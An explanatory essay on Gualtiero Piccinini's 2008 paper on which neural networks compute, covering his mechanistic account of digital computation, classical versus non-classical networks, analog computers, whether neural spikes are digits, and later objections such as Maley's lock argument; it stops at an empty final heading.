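# Gualtiero Piccinini's "Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't" (2008)

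## What does the paper ask, and what does it count as computing?

In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (2008), published in the journal *Neural Networks*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini asks whether neural networks perform computations in the sense used in computer science and computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. He defends four theses: many neural networks compute; some of these compute in a classical way, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates; others compute in a non-classical way; and still others do not compute at all. Brains, he writes, "may well fall into this last class."

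Computationalism, the view that cognition is a kind of computation, goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and has become the dominant theory of cognition in psychology, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. People often contrast it with connectionism, which explains cognition by the workings of neural networks. Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, rejects the contrast. He thinks everybody ought to be a connectionist in the broadest sense of the word, because brains plainly are neural networks. Whether those networks compute is still an open question, and nobody can settle it without a criterion for computing.

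The paper expands a shorter one, *Connectionist Computation* (2007), which Piccinini presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Orlando in August 2007. The organisers invited him to write the longer version for a special issue of the journal. In a July 2007 post on the philosophy blog Brains, also titled *Connectionist Computation*, he called the expanded paper "largely new" and gave its title as "Some Connectionist Systems Compute, Others Don't". When it appeared in March 2008, "neural networks" had replaced "connectionist systems" in the title and in all the theses. The new wording fits the contents better. A connectionist system is usually an artificial network for modelling cognition, with weighted connections set by learning, and the term doesn't fit a laptop or a brain well.

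The paper takes its criterion for computing from a companion piece, *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, October 2007), which gives a general account of what it takes for a physical system to compute. Piccinini later cited the two papers together as statements of the same account.

### Networks and strings

A neural network is a set of connected units, each of which turns the signals it receives into a signal it sends on. In a typical connectionist network, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, every unit has a numerical activation level, say between 0 and 1, and every connection has a weight, positive if it excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the product of the two:

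influence of *i* on *u* = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢᵤ

If a unit has activation 0.8 and its connection to another unit has weight −0.5, it contributes 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 to that unit's input. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and sets its own activation based on the sum, often by comparing it with a threshold.

This description includes no letters or instructions, which are what computability theory is about. A computation in the mathematical sense starts with a string, an ordered sequence of letters from a finite alphabet. A program, which is a list of instructions, specifies how to get from one string to the next. The computation is the resulting sequence of strings, or "snapshots". For example, the alphabet might have only the letters *a* and *b*, and the program might have a single instruction, which is to find the first *b* that has an *a* directly after it and swap the two. The instruction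 turns *baba* into *abba*, then *abab*, then *aabb*, where it no longer applies and the computation ends.

A rule relating the input to the final output can also describe the whole process: the output consists of the input's letters in alphabetical order. Piccinini notes that such rules are general, meaning they hold for every string from the alphabet, and input-specific, meaning the output depends on which letters make up the input and how they are arranged. Many mathematical operations are not computations in this sense. The natural numbers are not an alphabet, because there are infinitely many of them, so operations on the numbers themselves do not count. Integrating a function over a continuous domain does not count either.

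### Does computing require a program?

The conference paper starts from three claims that cannot all be true: connectionist systems, or at least the standard ones, compute; computing requires executing a program; and connectionist systems do not execute programs. According to Piccinini, many philosophers accept the second claim, so they must reject the first or the third.

Martin Roth gave up the third in a 2005 paper in *Mind and Language*. The argument goes back to Roth's dissertation, *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition* (2003), which took a connectionist model that seemed to have structured cognitive abilities without executing a program, and argued that it does execute one. On this view, the essential part of running a program is preserving its functional structure, which is roughly what depends on what, including what would have happened had things gone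 differently. Roth argued that a network can have this structure in another form, for example geometrically, whereas most people had assumed that a system could preserve it only by going through the right causes in the right order in time.

Giving up the first claim means denying that these networks compute. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a system computes only if internal representations of rules cause the steps it follows. A network whose behaviour comes from its connection weights, with no rules stored anywhere, would fail that condition, so by their account it would not compute.

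Piccinini rejects the second claim, that computing requires executing a program. *Computing Mechanisms* argues against it using machines that computer scientists agree compute. A finite state automaton is a device with a fixed number of internal states that takes in letters one at a time and changes state as it goes. With two states, it can keep track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. It has no list of instructions to consult. Neither does an ordinary Turing machine, the idealised device with a tape that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. Its table of state changes is built into it, and it does one job. Only a universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. Piccinini argues that if computing required executing a program, finite state automata and non-universal Turing machines would not compute,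 and that any account with this result is mistaken.

Robert Cummins kept the program requirement by counting a system as executing a program if it merely follows the steps that some program describes. By this definition, automata execute programs too. But the definition removes an explanation that computer scientists need. Machines that store and read instructions are far more flexible than machines that do not, and program execution can't explain the difference if both kinds execute programs.

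It is hard to say how much of the disagreement with Roth is about words. In a blog discussion, *Do Universal Turing Machines Execute Programs*, Piccinini granted that what counts as program execution is partly a matter of stipulation. Roth's networks do execute programs if the term is read loosely enough, but that loose reading is why Cummins's account could not distinguish an automaton from a laptop.

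Piccinini also argues the converse, that a machine can execute a program without computing. Some automatic looms execute programs, but they perform the same operations whatever thread they receive, and even if they receive none. This example is less secure than the automata, because someone could count the loom's control cards as its input, and the pattern of holes in a card looks much like a string. The puzzle doesn't depend on the looms, though, since the automata are enough to refute the second claim.

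### The mechanistic account

Piccinini explains what makes a system compute in terms of mechanisms rather than programs. A mechanism is a system that has its capacities because of its parts, their functions and the way they fit together. A part's function is what the part is for. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but only the pumping is their function. A part can fail to perform its function, so a computing mechanism can make mistakes, as when a faulty circuit gives the wrong sum. Stomachs are also mechanisms but don't compute, so the account needs further conditions. Piccinini offers these as the properties most central to computing mechanisms, not as a strict list of necessary and sufficient conditions.

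Piccinini first needs a physical counterpart to the letter, which he calls a digit. A digit is a state or item that belongs to one of finitely many types. The mechanism treats all digits of one type alike and can respond differently to different types. His example is a NOT gate, which turns each of two digit types into the other. Suppose the types are voltages near 0 and voltages near 5. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.3 volts are the same type of digit so long as both produce outputs close enough to 5 volts that any remaining difference doesn't affect the next gate. A voltage far from both values is not a digit. Different types don't always have to produce different outputs. An AND gate outputs 0 for the input pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), but it must still be able to respond differently to (1,1).

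One could group voltages in countless other ways, and this has worried philosophers. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, with no limits on how one maps computational states onto physical ones, nearly any object performs any computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, then on the simplest mapping view the rock is a NOT gate feeding its output back into itself. Piccinini replies that in a real computer the grouping is a fact about the machine, because its components settle only on certain voltages and the other components need them to do so in order to work.

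A single digit does not allow for much computing, so digits must also form strings, in which some physical relation puts them in order. The relation is spatial on a Turing machine's tape and temporal in a finite state automaton, where the first digit to arrive is the first in the string. A modern computer can scatter a long string across its memory and record the order in a list of addresses.

Piccinini's example is a circuit that adds two strings of four binary digits. It adds the digits in pairs from right to left, passing any carry to the next pair. Given 0101 and 0011, it should produce 1000, with a carry at each of the first three steps. Rearranging the second string as 0110 changes the output to 1011. Because the order of the digits affects the result, the circuit has to be wired so that digits in different positions go to different components.

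The result also depends on timing. If the first carry in 0101 + 0011 arrives after the circuit has dealt with the second pair, the result is 0110. Piccinini therefore requires synchrony, meaning that the parts must act within time intervals that keep the digits of a string together. He thinks people underrate a second reason for synchrony. A memory cell that switches from one digit to the other passes through all the voltages in between, which are not digits. This does no harm because the cell switches during an interval when its state does not affect the rest of the machine. Without synchrony, he concludes, there would be no well-defined digits and hence no complex computations.

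For Piccinini, a mechanism computes if its function is to turn strings of digits into further strings of digits by a rule. The rule must apply to every string of the relevant kind, and its output must depend on the particular input string and, in some machines, on the machine's internal state as well. The definition doesn't require the mechanism to contain the rule, so a network can compute without a program. Piccinini and Scarantino (2010) make this explicit in *Computation vs. information processing*, where they say that the rule need only specify how outputs relate to inputs, and that the system doesn't have to represent the rule or follow it step by step.

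### Why representation does not come in

Many philosophers would add that the digits must stand for something, because they take computation to be the manipulation of representations. Oron Shagrir still defends a version of this view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. Piccinini has argued against it since at least 2004. His simplest argument, from the post *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), is that one can program a computer to alphabetise meaningless strings of letters, like *baba* above. He and Scarantino make the same point by comparing the word "avocado" with a jumble of characters that represents nothing. Both are strings of digits, and a machine can compute over either.

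Piccinini does not deny that the states of ordinary computers nearly always represent something; his claim is about what makes a computation the one it is. In *Computation without Representation*, a blog post on his article of that name, he uses addition as a test case. Adding numbers is the same function whether one writes them in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, but as an operation on the numerals themselves, addition is a different function in each notation, and a circuit built for one would be useless for another. A commenter objected that only their shared meaning puts such different numerals in one group. Piccinini agreed that the two ways of sorting functions give different results, and held that computations are sorted by the strings of symbols they operate on.

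People often disagree about what the activity of a unit in a neural network represents, if it represents anything. Piccinini's account is very useful here because it lets us ask whether the network computes before settling that disagreement.

### What fails the test

An account of computing should also leave some things out. Piccinini uses a few stock examples, and they fail at different points.

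The weather does not meet the first requirement for computing, which is to be a mechanism, because its parts have no functions in the relevant sense. It also has no proper inputs, since a storm's initial conditions are not something that enters the storm, persists in it and comes out at the other end. Forecasters simulate the weather on computers, but describing something computationally does not make it a computer.

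Digestion meets more of the conditions for computing, because the digestive system is a mechanism that takes in food and puts out something else. But bites of food come in indefinitely many sizes, shapes and compositions, and scientists who study digestion do not sort them into finitely many types that could serve as digits. The order of the bites also matters little, because chewing and digestive fluids turn a meal into a fairly uniform mass.

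The argument from order needs some care, because a sorting machine also gives the same output for *baba* and *abab*. But the machine has to make different swaps depending on where the letters are, while the stomach destroys the arrangement of its food. The lack of digit types seems to me the stronger reason to deny that the stomach computes. Piccinini claims only that a computational theory of digestion would face serious difficulties, and he leaves the verdict to the science of digestion.

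Unlike the stomach, a truly random digit generator outputs a string of digits, but it does not compute, because no rule specifies which digit will come when. The "random" function on a laptop usually does compute, because it works out its digits from a starting value. A list of the truly random generator's outputs, made after it has finished, would not count as a rule. In discussing machines that might compute more than Turing machines can, Piccinini requires that one be able to specify the rule without waiting for the physical process to take place.

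Some cases remain unclear. When a commenter on the 2015 post suggested that simple enzymes might pass the test, Piccinini answered that some people think bacteria compute and that the question is empirical. It is also unclear what counts as a single logic gate, since anything that takes two kinds of input and gives an output in a definite logical relation to them can pass for one. Piccinini accepts this vagueness. Far fewer things can serve as gates in a larger computing mechanism, because each gate's output must be of the right type to be another's input, and the gates need a power source, the right connections and a common timing.

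## Which networks compute, and what separates the classical from the non-classical?

A laptop can be counted as a neural network, although a very specialised one, because a logic gate is a unit that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a laptop has a few billion of them wired together. Each gate does one of a handful of simple jobs, and engineers set the connections rather than having the network learn them. Counting a laptop as a neural network can seem odd because people usually treat the two as opposites. Piccinini (2015), in *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems*, attributes the surprise to "a misleading dichotomy".

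We can't tell from the label "neural network" whether a system computes, or how. In Piccinini's (2008) sense, a network computes classically if its computation breaks down into simpler computations that its parts perform.

### An adder made of gates

The circuit that adds two strings of four binary digits gives a small example of such a breakdown. Besides AND gates it needs OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gates, which output 1 if the two inputs differ. Let *a* and *b* be the two digits in a column, and *c* the carry from the column to its right. Five gates then handle the column:

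sum digit = (*a* XOR *b*) XOR *c*

carry out = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

For 0101 + 0011, the gates produce these values:

| Column, from the right | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* XOR *b* | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum digits, read from the bottom up, give 1000. Twenty gates do the whole addition, and going through what each gate did is enough to explain the result.

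The computational explanation ends with the logic gates. An engineer can explain how transistors make up an AND gate, but no transistor performs a smaller computation that contributes to the AND. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini therefore calls gates "primitive computing components". He allows for other primitives too. Old mechanical calculators contain no gates, and their simplest computing parts may work on several digits at once.

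### The networks of McCulloch and Pitts

The idea that neurons could work as gates is older than the electronic computer. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that a fixed number of excitatory inputs makes it fire, and that a single inhibitory input stops it. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that the connections never change. They knew that real neurons have shifting thresholds and that learning alters a net, but they argued that one can replace any net that changes in these ways with an equivalent net of neurons that don't change.

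Suppose a neuron needs two excitatory inputs to fire. If two other neurons have one excitatory connection each to it, it fires only when both fire, so it works as an AND gate. If they have two connections each, either one is enough, and it works as an OR gate. If one has two excitatory connections to it and the other has an inhibitory connection, it fires only when the first fires and the second does not. McCulloch and Pitts added a fourth element, which delays a signal by one step, and showed that these four are enough to build every net without loops.

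They used the method to explain an illusion. A cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin briefly, but it feels cold if it stays there. In their net, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fires, or if the cold receptor fires once and then stops. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. One can follow the signal through this net neuron by neuron, like a carry through the adder.

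Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, describes McCulloch and Pitts's nets as logic gates and combinations of logic gates, which puts them in the classical class. The nets also have the synchrony that Piccinini's account requires, because McCulloch and Pitts made all the neurons act in step. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, a post on the Brains blog, John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation to describe digital circuits in 1945, in the first paper on the design of an electronic general-purpose computer.

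Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts proved nothing about what their nets compute, and only remarked that the results would be easy to show. They also expected the nets to match Turing machines only with the help of a tape and some means of reading it and moving along it; on their own, the nets would compute less. Both points contradict the common claim that McCulloch and Pitts proved their nets could compute anything a Turing machine can. McCulloch himself helped spread this error, writing to a colleague that such nets "can compute any computable number".

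The logician Stephen Kleene later showed that the nets are equivalent to finite automata. A finite automaton cannot check whether strings of arbitrary length have as many 1s as 0s, because the count could grow without limit and the automaton has a fixed number of states. The nets still compute despite this limit, since finite automata compute. Computing power also doesn't separate classical from non-classical networks, since the four-bit adder is classical and can do very little.

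### Networks that compute only as a whole

Piccinini argues that most connectionist systems compute as well. They have parts with functions, and they turn a string of digits across the input units into a string across the output units according to a rule. But their units need not be logic gates. The units, weights and connections explain how the network arrives at its output, but they don't split the computation into smaller ones, so Piccinini calls typical connectionist systems "computationally primitive". A network with hundreds of units can be primitive in the same sense as a single AND gate. Piccinini classifies the computation these networks perform as non-classical.

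Digits come in finitely many types, but a unit's activation can often take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it unclear how activations could be digits. Piccinini answers that in most connectionist models, an activation counts as input or output only when it is near certain standard values, and only at certain times. Suppose an output unit climbs from 0.5 through 0.8 to 0.97 as the network settles. The 0.97 counts as a 1, and the earlier values don't count as digits, like the intermediate voltages in a memory cell that is switching. The timing matters most in networks with connections running in both directions, which process a single input over many cycles (Serban 2014, *Towards Explanatory Pluralism in Cognitive Science*).

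The comparison with memory cells is good but imperfect, because other components in a computer treat 4.9 and 5.1 volts alike, while in a connectionist model perhaps only the researcher treats 0.97 and 0.99 alike, by rounding them when recording the results. The digits would then depend on how someone describes the network, and Piccinini wants them to be a fact about the mechanism. His argument works best where the output units drive something else that responds in only two ways.

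It also applies only to the network's input and output units. The hidden units between them can take intermediate values that are never close to a standard one, so a network could compute as a whole even though its parts do not.

### A network that takes a majority

In a small example that is not Piccinini's, a network takes three binary digits *x*, *y* and *z* and outputs the majority digit. The adder already computes this function for its carry, because a column produces a carry exactly when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1.

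The network has one hidden unit, *h*, which receives *x* and *y*:

*h* = sigmoid(*x* + *y* − 1), where sigmoid(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The output unit receives *h* and *z*, and fires when

10*h* + 2.31*z* > 6.15

All eight possible inputs come down to six cases:

| *x* + *y* | *h* | Total if *z* = 0 | Output | Total if *z* = 1 | Output |
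|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 2.69 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0 | 7.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 7.31 | 1 | 9.62 | 1 |

The output is right every time. To break the computation down into ordinary gates, though, we would have to read *h* as a binary digit, so at least two of its three values would have to count as the same type. Values of the same type should give the same output for a given *z*, but no two of these values always do. When *z* is 1, the output unit fires for 0.5 but not for 0.269. The outputs for 0.5 and 0.731 differ when *z* is 0, and those for 0.269 and 0.731 differ whether *z* is 0 or 1. So no two-valued reading of *h* explains what the network does, while in the adder every signal between gates is a 0 or a 1.

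### Could the hidden value be a digit after all?

Digits need not come in only two types, so one could read *h* as a digit with three. The output unit divides the values of *h* into three bands. If *h* is 0.384 or less, the output is 0 whatever *z* is. If *h* is above 0.384 but no more than 0.615, the output is the same as *z*. If *h* is above 0.615, the output is 1 whatever *z* is. The output unit treats all values within a band alike and can respond differently to different bands, as the definition of a digit requires. On this reading, the hidden unit counts the 1s among *x* and *y*, and the output unit checks whether that count plus *z* is at least two. These two simpler computations would make the network classical.

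Such a reading is compatible with computability theory. Kleene generalised the nets of McCulloch and Pitts by letting each cell take any finite number of states.

A defender of the boundary could appeal to Piccinini's requirement that one gate's output be the right type of input for another. The hidden unit doesn't meet this requirement. Given 0.5 and 1 as inputs, a second copy of it would produce about 0.622, nearly midway between two of the standard values. But Piccinini also allows a computation's outputs to belong to a different alphabet from its inputs, and the only unit that has to use *h* can do so. The objection to the boundary therefore seems to succeed for this network.

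The argument has less force against large networks. Two values of a hidden unit are the same type of digit only if swapping one for the other never changes the output, whatever the values of the other units. With many hidden units, even a small change in one of them will sometimes change the output, so there are more types, each covering a narrower band of values. A hidden unit with twenty binary inputs can take up to 2²⁰ values, or just over a million. If the bands became narrow enough, noise in a physical unit would move its value from one band into the next. The mechanism could then no longer tell the types apart reliably, so they would not be digits.

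If this is right, the distinction between classical and non-classical networks is a matter of degree. It depends on how noisy the parts are and how small a difference the rest of the network responds to. Piccinini could probably accept this, since he already accepts some vagueness about what counts as a gate. He adds that his account is most informative about mechanisms whose computations can be broken down into simpler ones. That is a limitation, because it makes the account least informative about the typical connectionist network.

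### Do the weights represent anything?

O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, define computing differently. For them, a computation is a causal process that involves representations and whose course depends on what those representations are about. They want a definition that is wider than symbol manipulation, so that analog computers count, but narrower than "implementing a function", which they think everything does. On this definition, connectionist networks compute only if they contain representations whose content affects the processing.

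The usual candidate is the pattern of activation across the hidden units. O'Brien and Opie object that the weights drive the processing, and this pattern results from it. William Ramsey had argued in 1997 that there is no good reason to regard weights as representations, because everything a network has learned is spread over all of them and no single weight stands for a particular command.

To answer Ramsey, O'Brien and Opie studied a network that sorts colours, following a design by Laakso and Cottrell. Each input is a reflectance spectrum, a list of 61 numbers giving how much light a surface reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. The network has three hidden units and an output unit for each of five colours. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 such networks to nearly perfect accuracy, then compared the weights leading into the hidden units for every pair of networks. The 190 correlations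 scattered around zero, so networks that do the same job need not have similar weights.

O'Brien and Opie then trained networks on a smaller task, with about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and examined the weights into each hidden unit separately. In the example they give, a plot of the weights into one unit has much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the weights into the other two units match the average green and blue spectra. Multiplying each input number by its weight and adding the results measures how well the input fits that shape. They conclude that the weights represent the colours by resembling them, and that the network performs its task by means of this resemblance.

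This is a good explanation of how that network sorts colours, but it is less clear how far it generalises. One template per colour is a very natural solution with three colours and three hidden units, but a network with five colours and three hidden units has too few units for it. The majority network is also an awkward case, because its output unit has weights of 10 and 2.31, which don't obviously resemble anything in the task. By Piccinini's criterion, the network computes a majority whether or not its weights resemble anything.

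The colour network raises the opposite problem for Piccinini, because its outputs are binary but its input, the amount of reflected light, varies continuously and has no standard values to be near. Taken at face value, the inputs are not digits, so the network would not perform a digital computation, even though O'Brien and Opie regard it as a clear case of computing. In their analysis, each hidden unit compares the input to a template. Piccinini could accept this as an explanation of the mechanism and still deny that the comparisons are computations, because their results are graded.

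His general reply to accounts like theirs is that whether a system computes is a separate question from what it represents. Serban doubts that he can keep the two apart. On Piccinini's view, we have to look at how a mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings to find out which of its properties matter to the computation. Serban argues that relations between a system's inner states and things outside it may already count as semantic, or meaning-involving. The majority network suggests that they need not. To sort the values of *h*, we have to look beyond the hidden unit to the output unit, but only to see what makes the output unit fire, and we can do that without supposing that *h* is about anything.

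### Different networks, same function

Serban also objects to classifying networks by the input-output function they compute. Many different networks can compute the same function, so the classification is too coarse, and it puts a connectionist network in the same class as a classical system whenever their outputs agree. Serban prefers to classify networks by their pattern of connections, the rule that sets each unit's activation, and the way they learn.

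The objection is to a general strategy, but it bears on Piccinini's non-classical networks, since a rule linking inputs to outputs is the only computational description a primitive system has. The adder's carry gates, the network with the hidden unit *h*, and a single unit that fires when *x* + *y* + *z* exceeds 1.5 all compute a majority. Piccinini can distinguish the carry gates from the single unit because he also classifies computing mechanisms by their functional organisation, and only the carry gates divide the job into smaller computations. But if the network with *h* is primitive too, nothing computational separates it from the single unit.

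Piccinini could reply that the remaining difference is in the mechanism, not the computation, just as an AND gate made of relays computes the same thing as one made of transistors. That seems right, but people who build connectionist models of the mind often care most about the differences this reply leaves out. Serban gives the example of learning. Two networks with different learning rules may end up computing the same function, yet the choice of rule matters a great deal to a model of how children gradually pick up a language.

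## Which networks do not compute, and are brains among them?

On Piccinini's 2008 account, a network doesn't compute if its inputs or outputs aren't strings of digits, or if no suitable rule links them. A network whose output units fire at random regardless of its input has no such rule, so, like the truly random digit generator, it doesn't compute. A merely noisy network can still compute. If a unit's function is to copy its input and it succeeds nine times out of ten, the one failure is a mistake in the computation.

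### Networks that work on continuous quantities

The clearest case of a network without digits is the analog computer, which was common in the 1950s and 1960s. Analog computers solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time. They consist of units wired together, so they fit the broad definition of a neural network. One important unit is the integrator, which outputs the running total of its input.

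Suppose an integrator starts at 1 volt and feeds its output *x*, with the sign reversed, back into its own input. Its output then obeys this equation:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, with the solution *x* = e⁻ᵗ

The output falls to about 0.61 volts after half a second, 0.37 after one second and 0.14 after two. Every value it passes through is part of the answer, whereas in a typical connectionist network only the settled outputs are.

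No real analog computer is infinitely precise, but limited precision doesn't sort voltages into a finite number of types that could serve as digits. There is no point at which one type ends and the next begins. For example, a machine that can't distinguish voltages less than 0.01 apart can't tell 0.500 from 0.506, or 0.506 from 0.512, but it can tell 0.500 from 0.512.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini therefore leaves analog computers out of his account. He thinks they share the name "computer" partly by historical accident. People first called them differential analyzers, and probably renamed them because they competed with digital computers in the same market. He also says that whether such borderline machines really compute may be a matter of stipulation, which left him room to change his mind later.

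### Could spikes be digits?

The best candidates for digits in the brain are spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal. A neuron sends a spike in full or not at all, which is why McCulloch and Pitts could model neurons as logic gates. But spikes would also have to form strings, so if the absence of a spike counts as a 0, it must be clear where in the string each 0 falls.

The obvious way to turn spikes into digits is to divide time into slots and write 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for a slot without one. Suppose a neuron fires at 4, 11 and 18 milliseconds. With 5-millisecond slots, this gives 1011. If the slots start 2 milliseconds later, the same spikes give 1101. With 10-millisecond slots, two spikes fall in the second slot, and the scheme has no digit for that. A computer's clock sets when each slot begins and ends, and something in the nervous system would have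 to do the same for spikes.

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that the evidence is against spikes forming a digital code. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, summarises their reasons. Spikes do not occur within well-defined time intervals. A digital code needs exact synchrony, but neurons synchronise by degrees, and the degree seems to matter to how the brain works. Spikes make a difference through their frequency and timing, which are both graded. Firing is also partly random, and many chemical and metabolic influences raise or lower its probability by degrees. Some neurons don't use spikes at all and send signals that vary continuously in strength.

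Romain Brette makes the same point about timing in *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*. He writes that binary digits arrive in a steady rhythm and the machine groups them into blocks of, say, 16 or 32, while spikes arrive at irregular moments in continuous time.

The argument from timing is the strongest of these because it applies directly to what makes something a string. Some of the other differences Piccinini lists in 2025 are less convincing. He mentions that neurons can inhibit as well as excite one another, but so can the neurons in McCulloch and Pitts's nets, which are digital. He also mentions that brains are "small-world" networks, which combine tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes, while digital circuits need precise wiring. But a network can have this shape and still be precisely wired.

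Other candidates for digits have also failed. During the 1990s, some researchers looked for repeating groups of three or four spikes that might carry information. Such groups could have served as digits, but they turned out to be statistical artefacts. Position in the brain also carries information, a little like the position of a digit in a numeral, since neighbouring columns of cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Unlike digits, however, the columns have graded activity and blend into one another.

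Brains are not analog computers either. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini points out that analog computers work on variables that change continuously, while spikes are all-or-none events. Firing rates cannot take every value within their range, although people sometimes call them "analog" because they rise and fall by degrees. He and Bahar conclude that spike trains are neither analog nor digital, because they are graded like continuous signals but made up of discrete elements.

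### Does this show that brains don't compute?

Graded spikes inside the brain are not quite enough to show that it fails Piccinini's 2008 test for computation. The test depends on whether the inputs and outputs are digits, as it does for connectionist networks with graded hidden units. Piccinini treats time similarly. He notes that no mainstream study had found discrete, functionally relevant time steps in neural processes, but he does not conclude that brains don't compute, because some networks that compute digitally also lack discrete internal steps.

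The brain's inputs and outputs, such as light, sound and muscle force, vary continuously, which suggests that the brain as a whole does not turn strings of digits into strings of digits. The inputs and outputs of a region within the brain are mostly spike trains, so the argument from timing applies to it directly. A person adding binary numbers on paper is the difficult case, because that person does turn strings into strings by a rule. Piccinini allows that when people follow memorised instructions, some neural systems may approximate digital computation at a coarse level.

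Two anonymous readers of the 2025 paper raised a more general objection, that neurons might be graded individually and still form a digital system together. Piccinini replies that such a "virtual machine" needs stored instructions, memory addresses and program control, so the readers are assuming the architecture they mean to defend. This is too quick, because one reader asked only that the states of large populations of neurons map onto discrete states. His other reply is better. Almost any physical states can be made into digits, and Papadimitriou and colleagues showed in 2020 how groups of spiking neurons could in principle serve as digits. But this requires precise placement, clocks and control systems, and neuroscientists have found no sign of these in the brain. The evidence suggests that population activity stays graded.

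Brains sort things into categories, but this also doesn't show that they compute. People see sharp boundaries in a continuous range of colours, and animals switch from walking to running. A brain can produce such categories with graded signals, by exaggerating differences near a boundary.

### From not computing to computing in a wider sense

By the 2008 definition, this evidence would put brains among the networks that do not compute. Fodor had already drawn that conclusion in a 2005 letter to Piccinini, in which he agreed that neural processes appear to be nondigital and wrote that "what is usually characterized as computational neurology isn't computational."

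Piccinini and Bahar widen the meaning of "compute". They distinguish digital and analog computation from computation in a generic sense, and argue that neural processes are computations in this generic sense. Because these processes are neither digital nor analog, they call neural computation "sui generis", meaning a kind of its own. On the Brains blog, Piccinini described their article as perhaps the most significant he had published.

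A mechanism computes in the generic sense if its function is to process medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever variable or state the mechanism processes. It is medium-independent if the processing depends only on certain differences within it, and other physical materials could provide those differences too. A message in Morse code, for example, needs short signals, long signals and pauses, which can consist of sound, light or electric current.

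| System | Works on strings of digits? | Computes in the 2008 sense? | Computes in the generic sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typical connectionist network | Yes, at its inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Analog computer | No | No | Yes |
| Brain | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Stomach | No | No | No |

Piccinini's answer to whether brains compute changed from "probably not" to "yes", but his view of the brain changed much less. In 2008 he suspected that brains are not digital, and from 2013 he used evidence to argue that they are not. Calling the brain a generic computer is still more than relabelling it, because it adds the claim that what matters in neural signals is something like frequency and timing, which other materials could also provide. Digestion is different because the stomach has to break down actual food.

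The meaning of "non-classical" also changed. In 2008 it applied to one kind of digital computation, the kind that only a whole network performs. In the 2025 paper, "Classical" computation is digital and "Nonclassical" computation is nondigital. Brains compute Nonclassically in the new sense, whereas on the 2008 account nondigital networks did not compute at all. Piccinini now places networks with digital inputs and outputs but nondigital steps in between, including the typical non-classical networks of 2008, in what he calls a grey area.

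Piccinini needs the new terms for an argument about the language of thought, the hypothesis that some thinking uses language-like representations in the brain. In Fodor's version, these representations are strings of symbols that the brain processes much as a digital computer would. Piccinini argues that this version requires digital hardware, which brains lack. He accepts a Nonclassical version, in which some neural representations share some of the structure of natural language but are graded rather than digital.

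### Do locks compute too?

The generic notion of computation has to include brains without including almost everything else. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that it can't. His argument concerns whether we first establish that a system follows a rule or that its vehicles are medium-independent.

To study whether a brain computes, one would have to start with the system, find the rule it follows, and then check whether the rule depends on only some of its physical properties. Maley applies this procedure to an ordinary cylinder lock. The input is the pattern of heights along the key, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is locked or unlocked. The heights matter, but the key's colour, temperature and material do not, as long as it is rigid enough. Working this way is also the lock's function. By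 this test the lock computes, and so do lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

Another approach wouldn't settle whether brains compute. It starts with rules that are medium-independent by definition, like those of a Turing machine, and counts a system as computing if someone built it to follow them. This includes laptops and excludes locks. But neuroscientists discover the equations for how a neuron's voltage changes rather than defining them, and the equations don't establish that the same rules could apply to something other than voltage. We could only stipulate that brains compute, which an account of computing shouldn't require.

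Maley also rejects two reasons that Piccinini and Bahar gave for thinking that spike trains are medium-independent. One was that spike trains look similar whether they come from the eye, the ear or the skin. Maley answers that this concerns what causes the spikes, not which of their properties matter to the processing. The other was that a silicon circuit could produce the same spike trains. Maley answers that this shows only that different devices can do the same job, as corkscrews of different designs do. But all corkscrews act on corks, and Piccinini himself doesn't count them as medium-independent.

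### Replies to the dilemma

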